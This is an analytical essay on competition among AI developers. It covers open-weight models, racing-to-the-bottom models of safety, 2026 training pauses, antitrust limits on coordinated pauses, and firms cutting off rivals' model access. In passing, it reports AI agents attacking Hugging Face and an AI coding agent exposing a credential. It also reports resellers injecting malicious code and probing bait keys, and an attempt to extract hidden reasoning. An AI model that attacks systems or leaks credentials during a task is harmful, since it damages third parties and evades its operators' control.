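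He is less critical of Amodei's other requests. He acknowledges that the tests would apply to Claude too and that chip controls are not aimed at a rival business model. But he makes a form of the regulatory-capture charge, warning that legally required testing could become expensive paperwork that only the largest companies can afford.

Masnick has a good answer to the claim that distillation makes misuse more likely, at least if the tests are reliable. But he does not answer Amodei's main objection, that distillation helps China make up for its shortage of chips. An American testing requirement would not cover a model that the Chinese army kept for itself.

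Masnick's larger claim also depends on how much open-weight developers rely on distillation. He doubts that Moonshot could have built K3 by distilling Fable 5, which had been available only briefly. Uren reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also wrote that distillation could not explain K3's performance. If they are right, Moonshot could probably have built a strong model without distillation, and a crackdown on it would hurt open-weight developers less than Masnick suggests.

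### What the signatories stand to gain

Many of the letter's supporters would profit from cheap and plentiful models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that a company's business model can help predict its position. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs a model, and Forlini adds that users of open models may become its main customers as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. Nvidia also has a reason to oppose Amodei's preferred alternative, tighter chip controls, because Huang has described China as a potential $50 billion market. Together AI and Fireworks, which host models, also signed. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which his company would welcome as a buyer of AI.

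These interests explain much of the coalition's enthusiasm without making its arguments wrong. A hosting company can want more business and still be right that its customers need a second supplier. The signatures of OpenAI and Google are not clearly stronger evidence, even though both companies mainly sell closed models and so seem to have signed against their interests. Signing required little of them, and they did so only after their absence had attracted attention.

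The signatories have a mixed record of releasing open-weight models themselves. Nvidia publishes models with their weights, datasets and training techniques, and SpaceX's AI division says it plans to publish the weights of its Grok models. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg warned in July that restrictions on Chinese AI risked "concentrating power", three months after Meta launched a closed flagship model.

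## The argument that racing weakens safety

Some researchers think the main hazard is rivalry itself, whether the developers keep their models closed, like OpenAI and Anthropic, or publish their weights, like Moonshot and DeepSeek. A developer that spends longer on testing and security may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to take less care than it would like. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites Amanda Askell and others, who call this a collective action problem, in which every developer would be better off if all cooperated but each believes it gains by defecting.

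### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

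A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score (capability minus safety level) is 0, and B can win with any safety level below 0.5. Winning with a safety level just below 0.5 is worth almost 0.5 to B, while letting A win is worth only 0.4 (a 0.8 chance of success, which B values at 0.5). B therefore cuts its precautions to overtake A.

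To stay ahead, A has to take less care. At a safety level of 0.6, A's score rises to 0.2, and B would have to lower its own safety level below 0.3 to beat it. Winning would then be worth less than 0.3 to B, while letting A win is worth exactly 0.3. B therefore has no reason to try, and A wins with a 40% chance of disaster.

When capabilities are known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity in the example were 1 instead of 0.5, A's safety level would fall to 0.3 and the chance of disaster would rise to 70%. If enmity stayed at 0.5 but B's capability were 0.7, B would still lose, but A's lead would shrink to 0.1 and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

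The paper also averages over many possible races by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a ceiling, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, and risk falls as µ rises. With µ set to 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
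|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

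Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is safest when teams do not know how close it is, because they cannot adjust their precautions to stay just ahead. AI developers are closer to having full information, since public benchmarks soon show them how they compare.

Later models qualify this result. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that teams have less reason to cut corners when they learn they are far apart, and more when they learn they are close. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, modelled developers that copy whichever strategy is most successful. Developers that ignored safety won when the race was short, but developers' interests conflicted with the public's only under some combinations of risk and timing, so regulating every race the same way could backfire.

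The original model also assumes that precautions never help a team to win. Amodei disagrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he describes a "Race to the Top" in which good safety practices attract staff and so push other companies to adopt them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws others into racing on capabilities as well as safety, which is not worthwhile if even the best current safety practice is inadequate.

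### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers' own policies provide some of the best evidence that competition affects safety. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs before release. When OpenAI revised it in April 2025, the company said "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its standards in response to a rival, but they still allow it to do so.

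Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) describes the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy then in force, which required stronger safeguards for a model that reached a certain danger level. If Anthropic could not supply them at once, it had to weaken the model or postpone its release. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, a change Transformer covered under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. The new rule closely resembles the equilibrium in the racing model, where a team takes only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

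Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals do not, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails.

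Companies list almost every risk in a prospectus, so the warning shows that Anthropic recognises the cost of safety, not that it has skimped on safety to avoid that cost. The company also has some protection from shareholders who might want it to hurry. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against the responsible development of AI, and its founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

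### The pauses of 2026

Developers have nevertheless slowed down even when doing so put them at a disadvantage. Infobae, citing Bloomberg, describes an early case from February 2025, when Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. At the time, competitors were rushing to release their own models and Amodei was closing a large funding round. He ordered almost a week of further tests, which showed that the model was less capable than feared. He later called the delay "painful".

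The pauses of 2026 were longer. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this type on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

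Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as later writing that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Interruptions that officials imposed, such as the removal of Fable 5 from the market in June, are not evidence of restraint by developers.

On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the start of pretraining, the first and costliest stage of building a model, moving it from November to January. This may be Anthropic's most expensive voluntary step. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

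Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. Anthropic will extend the delay in pre-training its next model if it is not satisfied in January, though smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time. It is also trying out a 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using that model for research on making later ones more capable.

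Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic's training delay is significant. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see training begin, so only Anthropic can say how long the delay lasted. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. But the blog accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

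Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day the delay was announced, WPXI reports. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what shareholders thought of the delay.

These pauses contradict the claim that competition always overrides safety, but they are easier to reconcile with the racing model, which predicts that a leader will use its lead for safety. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest American rival, pausing for six weeks would use up about half of that lead.

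The August pauses at two closely matched companies need another explanation, and the attack on Hugging Face may be one. In the model, enmity measures how bad a rival's win would be for a developer compared with a disaster. Developers who come to fear a disaster more will therefore behave as if they had less enmity, even if they want to win as much as before. If the attack had this effect, the companies may become less cautious as their memory of it fades.

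The pauses also slowed companies that had been speeding up. According to WPXI, the evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

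### Proposals to slow down together

Many people inside the companies want such a system. On 28 July 2026, four days after the letter defending open weights, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published another letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

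The open letter reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* describes a collective action problem in which each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out that the signatories want to prepare for a slowdown, not begin one. This made the letter easier to sign, and it did not commit any company to falling behind its competitors.

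Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that more capable versions of the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have done catastrophic damage. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He argued that researchers could make good use of an extra year or two with current models.

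He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer would give outside experts access much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this by itself and has since begun working with such evaluators.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
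- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI soon promised to admit evaluators too. Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

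On 30 November, alongside broader proposals for testing, Amodei asked for a law that would make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal for a flexible limit on how far AI may surpass people. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarises their statement as also calling for common safety rules, because without them a careful company would lose out to careless ones. The leaders did not explain what part the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

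### What competition law forbids

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a contract to stop training stronger models for six months, American courts might treat it like a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that courts judge some agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, but usually condemn price-fixing and agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. An agreement among competitors not to develop or release products looks like a limit on output.

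The developers might not fare much better under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might view AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't party to any sale. But to find out, a company would have to risk years of litigation and, if it lost, triple damages. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

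The legal risk depends on the design of the agreement. In Alaga and Schuett, *Coordinated pausing*, a failed test for dangerous capabilities triggers the pause. The developer stops work on the model, other developers are told and stop work on similar ones, and all resume once they meet set safety thresholds. Felstead considers three versions of this scheme:

- If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
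- If the developers sign a formal pact, courts might condemn it outright.
- If each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that the companies had an illegal agreement. Anthropic's delay avoids this problem because the company acted alone, but that also means nothing in the delay stops a competitor from using the time to catch up.

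Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, should explain how they would treat safety agreements. A law requiring developers to stop at defined danger thresholds would be cleaner, since obeying a legal order is not a conspiracy, but Felstead considers such a law unlikely soon. He also opposes a general exemption for AI companies, which could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), he looks for ways to permit safety cooperation while keeping the core principles of competition law.

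### Open-weight developers outside an agreement

An agreement among the leading closed developers would leave out the developers close behind them. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that open-weight models lagged by four months on average. If the leaders stopped for six months, an open-weight developer with that lag that kept its pace would catch up after four months and be ahead by the end. Anthropic, as quoted by Felstead, has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets "the least cautious actors" catch up. In the racing model, a smaller lead also means less safety, so the race could be more dangerous after such an agreement expired than it was before.

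This calculation probably overstates how quickly a follower would catch up. A developer that relies on distillation or published methods has less to copy when the leaders stop, so it would probably slow down as it approached them. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes would also set the leaders back less than a full stop, because they could continue other research while they waited. But a developer that can make advances without copying, as some people believe Moonshot can, would slow down less.

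An open-weight release could also defeat the purpose of a pause. If the signatories stopped work because a type of model could help with cyberattacks, and a developer outside the agreement published the weights of a similar model, the capability would be available despite the pause.

Open weights can also make a race less dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology as one way to reduce enmity between teams, and a company that can use its rival's model has less to lose if the rival wins. But publishing weights also brings more teams within reach of the lead, which usually increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' theoretical model. Nobody has measured enmity between AI developers, so the theoretical model cannot show which effect is stronger for AI.

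The leaders could invite open-weight developers to join, but a follower that expects to overtake them during a pause has little reason to accept. Evaluators would also need access to the follower's training runs, because developers publish weights only after the training that an agreement is meant to slow. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with the chip controls and action against distillation that he had already requested in July, so that Chinese developers cannot use the time to overtake. That would protect the leaders' position while they took more care, but it would also make their agreement harder to distinguish from an attempt to hold back cheaper competitors.

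## Cutting off tools, resellers and rival products

A closed developer can, on its own, hold back a competitor that depends on its models by cutting off access. Since mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have withdrawn access from coding tools and other AI developers, or threatened to, and both have tightened their rules on who may buy or resell their models. They usually cite reliability, security or breaches of contract, but critics suspect they want to steer customers towards their own products. A genuine security cut-off should make sense even if the customer is not a competitor, and it should end once the stated problem is fixed.

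### Claude subscriptions in outside harnesses

A flat-rate Claude subscription gives heavy users far more usage than the same money would buy through the API. Anthropic intended subscribers to code with Claude Code, but OpenCode let them use their subscriptions outside it. Users logged in with their Claude accounts, and OpenCode labelled its requests as coming from Claude Code, so Anthropic's servers accepted them at the flat rate.

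In January 2026, Anthropic began blocking requests disguised in this way, VentureBeat reports. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said outside harnesses introduced bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic could not properly diagnose. The new filters also banned some users by mistake, and Anthropic said it was reversing those bans.

Many programmers thought the real reason for the block was cost. Claude Code limits how fast a subscriber can use the model, while an agent in OpenCode could write, test and correct code all night. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer hostile". Another developer thought Anthropic had been gentle with people abusing their subscriptions, since it could have closed their accounts or billed them at API prices.

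After the block, OpenCode users could still pay for Claude through the API, but they lost the flat rate. OpenCode's makers immediately launched a $200-a-month plan that reportedly sends requests through a business API service. OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, also said he would work with OpenAI to let subscribers to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use their plans inside OpenCode. Anthropic later added a legal demand to its technical block.

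OpenAI had a commercial reason to help. Claude was the top choice among the programmers who use agents most, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*. Accepting the tools those programmers already used could help OpenAI win them as customers.

In May 2026, Anthropic announced that paid subscribers could use outside harnesses again, but only by drawing on a separate monthly credit. Many subscribers were angry, and some said they were switching to Codex. Sam Altman offered new business customers two months of free Codex use. Axios doubts that OpenAI can stay generous for long. A person might send a few hundred requests a day, while an agent can generate thousands, so every developer will eventually have to move away from unlimited plans.

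The credit is evidence that Anthropic was motivated by cost, because it caps what an outside harness can cost the company but does not remove the harness's bugs. Shihipar's reason could still have been genuine, since faults may be easier to trace when a harness has an approved route and no longer has to pass itself off as Claude Code. But cost explains both the block and the terms on which Anthropic lifted it. Those terms still favour Claude Code, since subscribers can spend only the credit in other harnesses.

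### Anthropic's refusals to supply rivals

Anthropic has also cut off companies because of who owned them or what they made. In June 2025, it gave the coding tool Windsurf less than a week's notice that it was withdrawing nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3 models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said that selling Claude to OpenAI would be odd, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for customers who would stay.

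Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude while OpenAI was expected to buy the company, which disrupted service for Windsurf's users. VentureBeat reports that Windsurf removed direct access to Claude for free users, asked people to supply their own API keys and promoted Google's Gemini as an alternative. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, and Windsurf restored direct access for paying users weeks after the cut. The timing suggests that Anthropic, which had not accused Windsurf of misusing Claude, objected to the expected owner.

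In August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Sources told Wired that OpenAI had been using Claude to benchmark its own models and compare their responses to safety tests with Claude's. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using its coding tools. It told Wired it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, which can help developers find weaknesses in their own models by testing them against a competitor's.

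xAI employees lost access to Claude in January 2026, in the same week as the harness block. They had been using it through Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers. In a memo published by the journalist Kylie Robison, xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against "all its major competitors". VentureBeat's sources described the cutoff as a separate enforcement of Anthropic's commercial terms, which forbid customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service".

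That clause gives Anthropic a lot of discretion, because almost any coding tool competes with Claude Code. Anthropic can supply a tool for years and invoke the clause when the tool becomes a threat. But such clauses are common in the industry. OpenAI and xAI sell models of their own, so neither depended on Claude to stay in business, though losing it probably made their programmers less productive. Anthropic's reason for these refusals is commercial. It does not want to help its competitors build better products, and it would have little reason to refuse a bank the same access.

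### OpenAI's reversal over Cursor

SpaceX announced in June 2026 that it would buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August, according to Shah and Kalia of Reuters. On 28 August, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November.

OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It wrote that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI now belong to SpaceX. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice of cancellation the contract permitted, but said it would not supply future models in the meantime, including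 Astra, its most capable.

The plan threatened developers who had chosen Cursor partly because it let them switch between companies' models. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, notes that these developers could still have used supported OpenAI models through their own API keys. It argues that the withdrawal turned model access into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex.

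The cut-off never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build on 30 November, and two days later the companies reached a new agreement. Grok Build will keep OpenAI's models and offer the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

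Grok Build still has the owner that OpenAI said it could not trust, so OpenAI either found the new protections sufficient or decided that the business was worth the risk. Clubic relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI wants more revenue before it goes public, and that SpaceX wants to keep popular models in its expensive purchase and might like OpenAI to rent its data centres. Anthropic reportedly already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Personal hostility may also have played a part, since Musk had recently lost a $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI.

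If OpenAI was worried about how SpaceX would use the models' outputs, that would explain why it threatened to leave and then accepted a stricter contract. Wanting to weaken a competitor fits the August decision but not the December one, which gives Grok Build better models than it had before. The threat could still have helped Codex, because companies choosing a coding tool that autumn had to expect Cursor to lose OpenAI's models.

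### Why routers matter to open-weight models

Routers make it practical to divide work between expensive and cheap models, as the July letter on open weights proposed. A company can use one account and one piece of software to have a cheap open model summarise an email and to send a hard programming problem to Claude or GPT.

A company can save a lot by using a router to split its work between open and closed models. If an open model costs a sixth as much per token as a closed one, roughly the ratio in the Mozilla figures on revenue and use, moving 80% of tokens to the open model cuts the company's bill by two thirds. If the router lost access to the closed model, the company would need a second supplier and new software to divide the work. Some companies would do that, but others would find it simpler to send everything to the closed developer.

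OpenRouter, the best-known router, offers more than 300 open and closed models. It charges the developers' own prices and takes a 5.5% fee when customers add credit, according to *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The payments company Stripe announced in August that it was buying OpenRouter, reportedly for about $7.5 billion.

### OpenAI's approval rule

On 21 October 2026, OpenAI announced that routers would need its permission. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require prior review and approval for any service that lets third parties "directly access OpenAI models". An app does not need approval merely because it uses GPT to run its own features.

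OpenAI says it wants the same safeguards wherever people access its models. Approved services must meet its safety standards, investigate suspected misuse and coordinate enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Huxiu explains that a router often sends many customers' requests through one OpenAI account, so OpenAI cannot tell an attacker from the other customers, and closing the account would cut off all of them. OpenAI therefore offers an identifier called SafetyID to tell a router's users apart without learning who they are. It also expects approved routers to keep out people another router has banned.

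Some resellers deserve scrutiny. Huxiu describes an audit, *Real Money, Fake Models*, in which unofficial resellers' services performed up to 47% worse than the official API. In about 46% of identification tests, the model failed to match the one the reseller claimed to sell. Another study, *Your Agent Is Mine*, examined 28 paid resellers and 400 free ones. Nine injected malicious code into the answers, and 17 tried to use Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait.

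OpenAI also has commercial reasons for the rule. Huxiu reports that some resellers use pools of stolen or shared accounts and charge 5% to 30% of the official price. According to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026), the same policy update tightened OpenAI's ban on training competing models, three weeks after the company disclosed an attempt to use thousands of accounts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. A router that identifies its users can help OpenAI stop such copying.

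The rule threatens anonymous services most. Huxiu gives the example of b.ai, a router launched by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, which had more than two million users by July. It advertises anonymous payment, so it would have to change its business or stop offering GPT. OpenRouter is more likely to pass a review, and approval could protect it from smaller competitors. But an approved router becomes more dependent on OpenAI, which can later change the conditions.

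The policy does not require routers to drop open-weight models or favour GPT, which counts against reading it as a direct attack on open competitors. But it sets no criteria or deadline for approval, so OpenAI could reject a router for sending too much work to cheaper models without having to admit it. Such abuse would be easier to spot if OpenAI gave written reasons for each refusal and allowed appeals to someone outside the company.

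### The leaks at OpenRouter's hosts

Four weeks after OpenAI's announcement, researchers at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, published evidence that some of the companies behind AI services were mishandling customers' data. From July to November, the researchers sent nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords, keys and web links, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. They sent each one to a single provider in a single request, so anyone who used it must have seen that request or a copy.

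The researchers found three kinds of failure:

- **Compromised hosts.** Outsiders obtained prompts from at least three companies that host models. They stole a couple of hundred fake Amazon keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests.
- **Resellers reading prompts.** Several resellers on a marketplace for model access could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools, without breaking into anything.
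- **Ignored privacy settings.** Systems belonging to a Chinese AI developer opened secret links from more than half the prompts sent to its models, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. The share was about two thirds for prompts whose settings forbade the provider to collect or keep data.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (22 November 2026) reported no breach of the company's own systems. OpenRouter removed three hosts, notified customers who might be affected and withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints, the individual connections through which it reaches hosted models. Some withdrawals were precautionary. The company also plans to run similar tests itself.

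In its notice, OpenRouter did not name the hosts it removed. ITHome and ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* name Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that all three have disclosed incidents, but that nobody has officially linked them to the removals.

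Together AI, Phala and Novita disclosed different failures, according to ENTER.CO. At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a credential, and an outsider used it to download stored prompts. An attacker broke into one of Phala's servers. At Novita, a routing error sent some customers' requests to the Chinese developer MiniMax for more than five months.

The affected models at these three hosts came from MiniMax, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. OpenAI's models run on servers that OpenAI or its cloud partners control, so a break-in at a company hosting Kimi or DeepSeek would not normally expose a request to GPT. The leaks therefore give little support to a rule about access to OpenAI's models. The evidence about resellers is more relevant, because a reseller that passes requests to GPT can read them.

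The leaks involved companies that Dragos found had failed to protect their users, whereas OpenAI's rule is mainly about users who misuse its models. A review of how a router stores and forwards prompts would help with both problems.

HD Moore, who led the Dragos research, recommends that organisations run models on their own machines where possible, and otherwise buy directly from a major provider instead of using a router's standard pool of hosts. The first option requires open weights, but companies that cannot afford the hardware may respond to the leaks by moving to OpenAI or Anthropic. Open-weight models could lose some customers because of distrust of hosts, even if no closed developer cuts anyone off.

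### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic also restricts customers by nationality. Under a policy in force since 12 November 2026, companies headquartered or legally registered in a region that Anthropic does not support, such as China, cannot use Claude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that the ban also applies to companies elsewhere that are controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations in such a region. Anthropic announced the update on 8 October and called it a clarification of its existing policy.

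When Anthropic first adopted an ownership test in September 2025, it argued that authoritarian governments can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services even when those companies operate abroad. The test makes it harder for a company to get round the ban by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. But it is a crude measure of danger, because it excludes a Chinese-owned games studio along with a supplier to the Chinese army.

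The rule has a clearer security purpose than the refusals to supply OpenAI and xAI, since it covers companies that do not compete with Anthropic. It still benefits Anthropic commercially, because it denies Claude to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese open-weight developers. The rule may also hurt Chinese-owned routers. EasyRouter, launched in May by the head of the Chinese company Cheetah Mobile, advertises Claude alongside DeepSeek and more than 40 other models. If EasyRouter's owners are mainly Chinese, Anthropic's policy bars it from using Claude, however carefully it checks its users.

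### When refusing to supply is illegal

The companies have mostly fought these disputes with contracts and rival offers. Neither VentureBeat's nor Axios's account of the harness dispute mentions a complaint to a competition authority. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into Meta's exclusion of rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp, but that case concerned access to a messaging service rather than a model.

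American law generally lets a company choose its customers. A refusal to supply a competitor can violate Section 2 of the Sherman Act, but only if the company has a monopoly or a dangerous probability of gaining one. That would be hard to prove here. When Anthropic withdrew its flat rate from OpenCode, OpenAI offered its own. Windsurf also had an alternative in Gemini. Anthropic leads in customer spending on the Vercel router, but that is only one sales channel. A plaintiff would probably have to persuade a court that the best coding models form a separate market.

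Even a monopolist rarely has a duty to deal with its competitors. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains had for years sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and refused to sell its competitor lift tickets even at retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had given up profitable sales to harm a smaller competitor and had no good business reason to do so.

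In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court kept that exception narrow. It rejected a claim that Verizon had broken the Sherman Act by giving competitors poor access to its telephone network, and placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon sold this access only because a telecommunications law required it to. The Court also worried that forcing companies to share what they had built would discourage investment and leave judges to set prices and terms.

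Windsurf would have had the best argument under *Aspen Skiing*. Anthropic had supplied it voluntarily, then refused its business while still selling the same models to others. But if Anthropic was as short of computing power as Kaplan said, it could have sold the freed capacity elsewhere without giving up profit. OpenCode's case would be weaker, since Anthropic still sold Claude to OpenCode's users at the ordinary API price. Cursor also had a long relationship with OpenAI, but its contract let OpenAI cancel after a takeover, and OpenAI never stopped supplying it.

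European law also requires a plaintiff to show that the supplier is dominant. The traditional test for a refusal to supply comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that a refusal is abusive only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable, with no real or potential substitute. A coding tool that can switch to another developer's model would almost certainly fail this test.

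The court relaxed the rule in its *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025. Google had refused to make Android Auto, its system for using phone apps in cars, compatible with an app from the energy company Enel for finding and booking charging points. The court held that access need not be indispensable when a dominant company has built a platform for other businesses to use as well as itself. A refusal can then be abusive if it harms competition, even if the excluded app survives without access. The company can justify refusing if access would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must provide access within a reasonable time, and can charge an appropriate fee.

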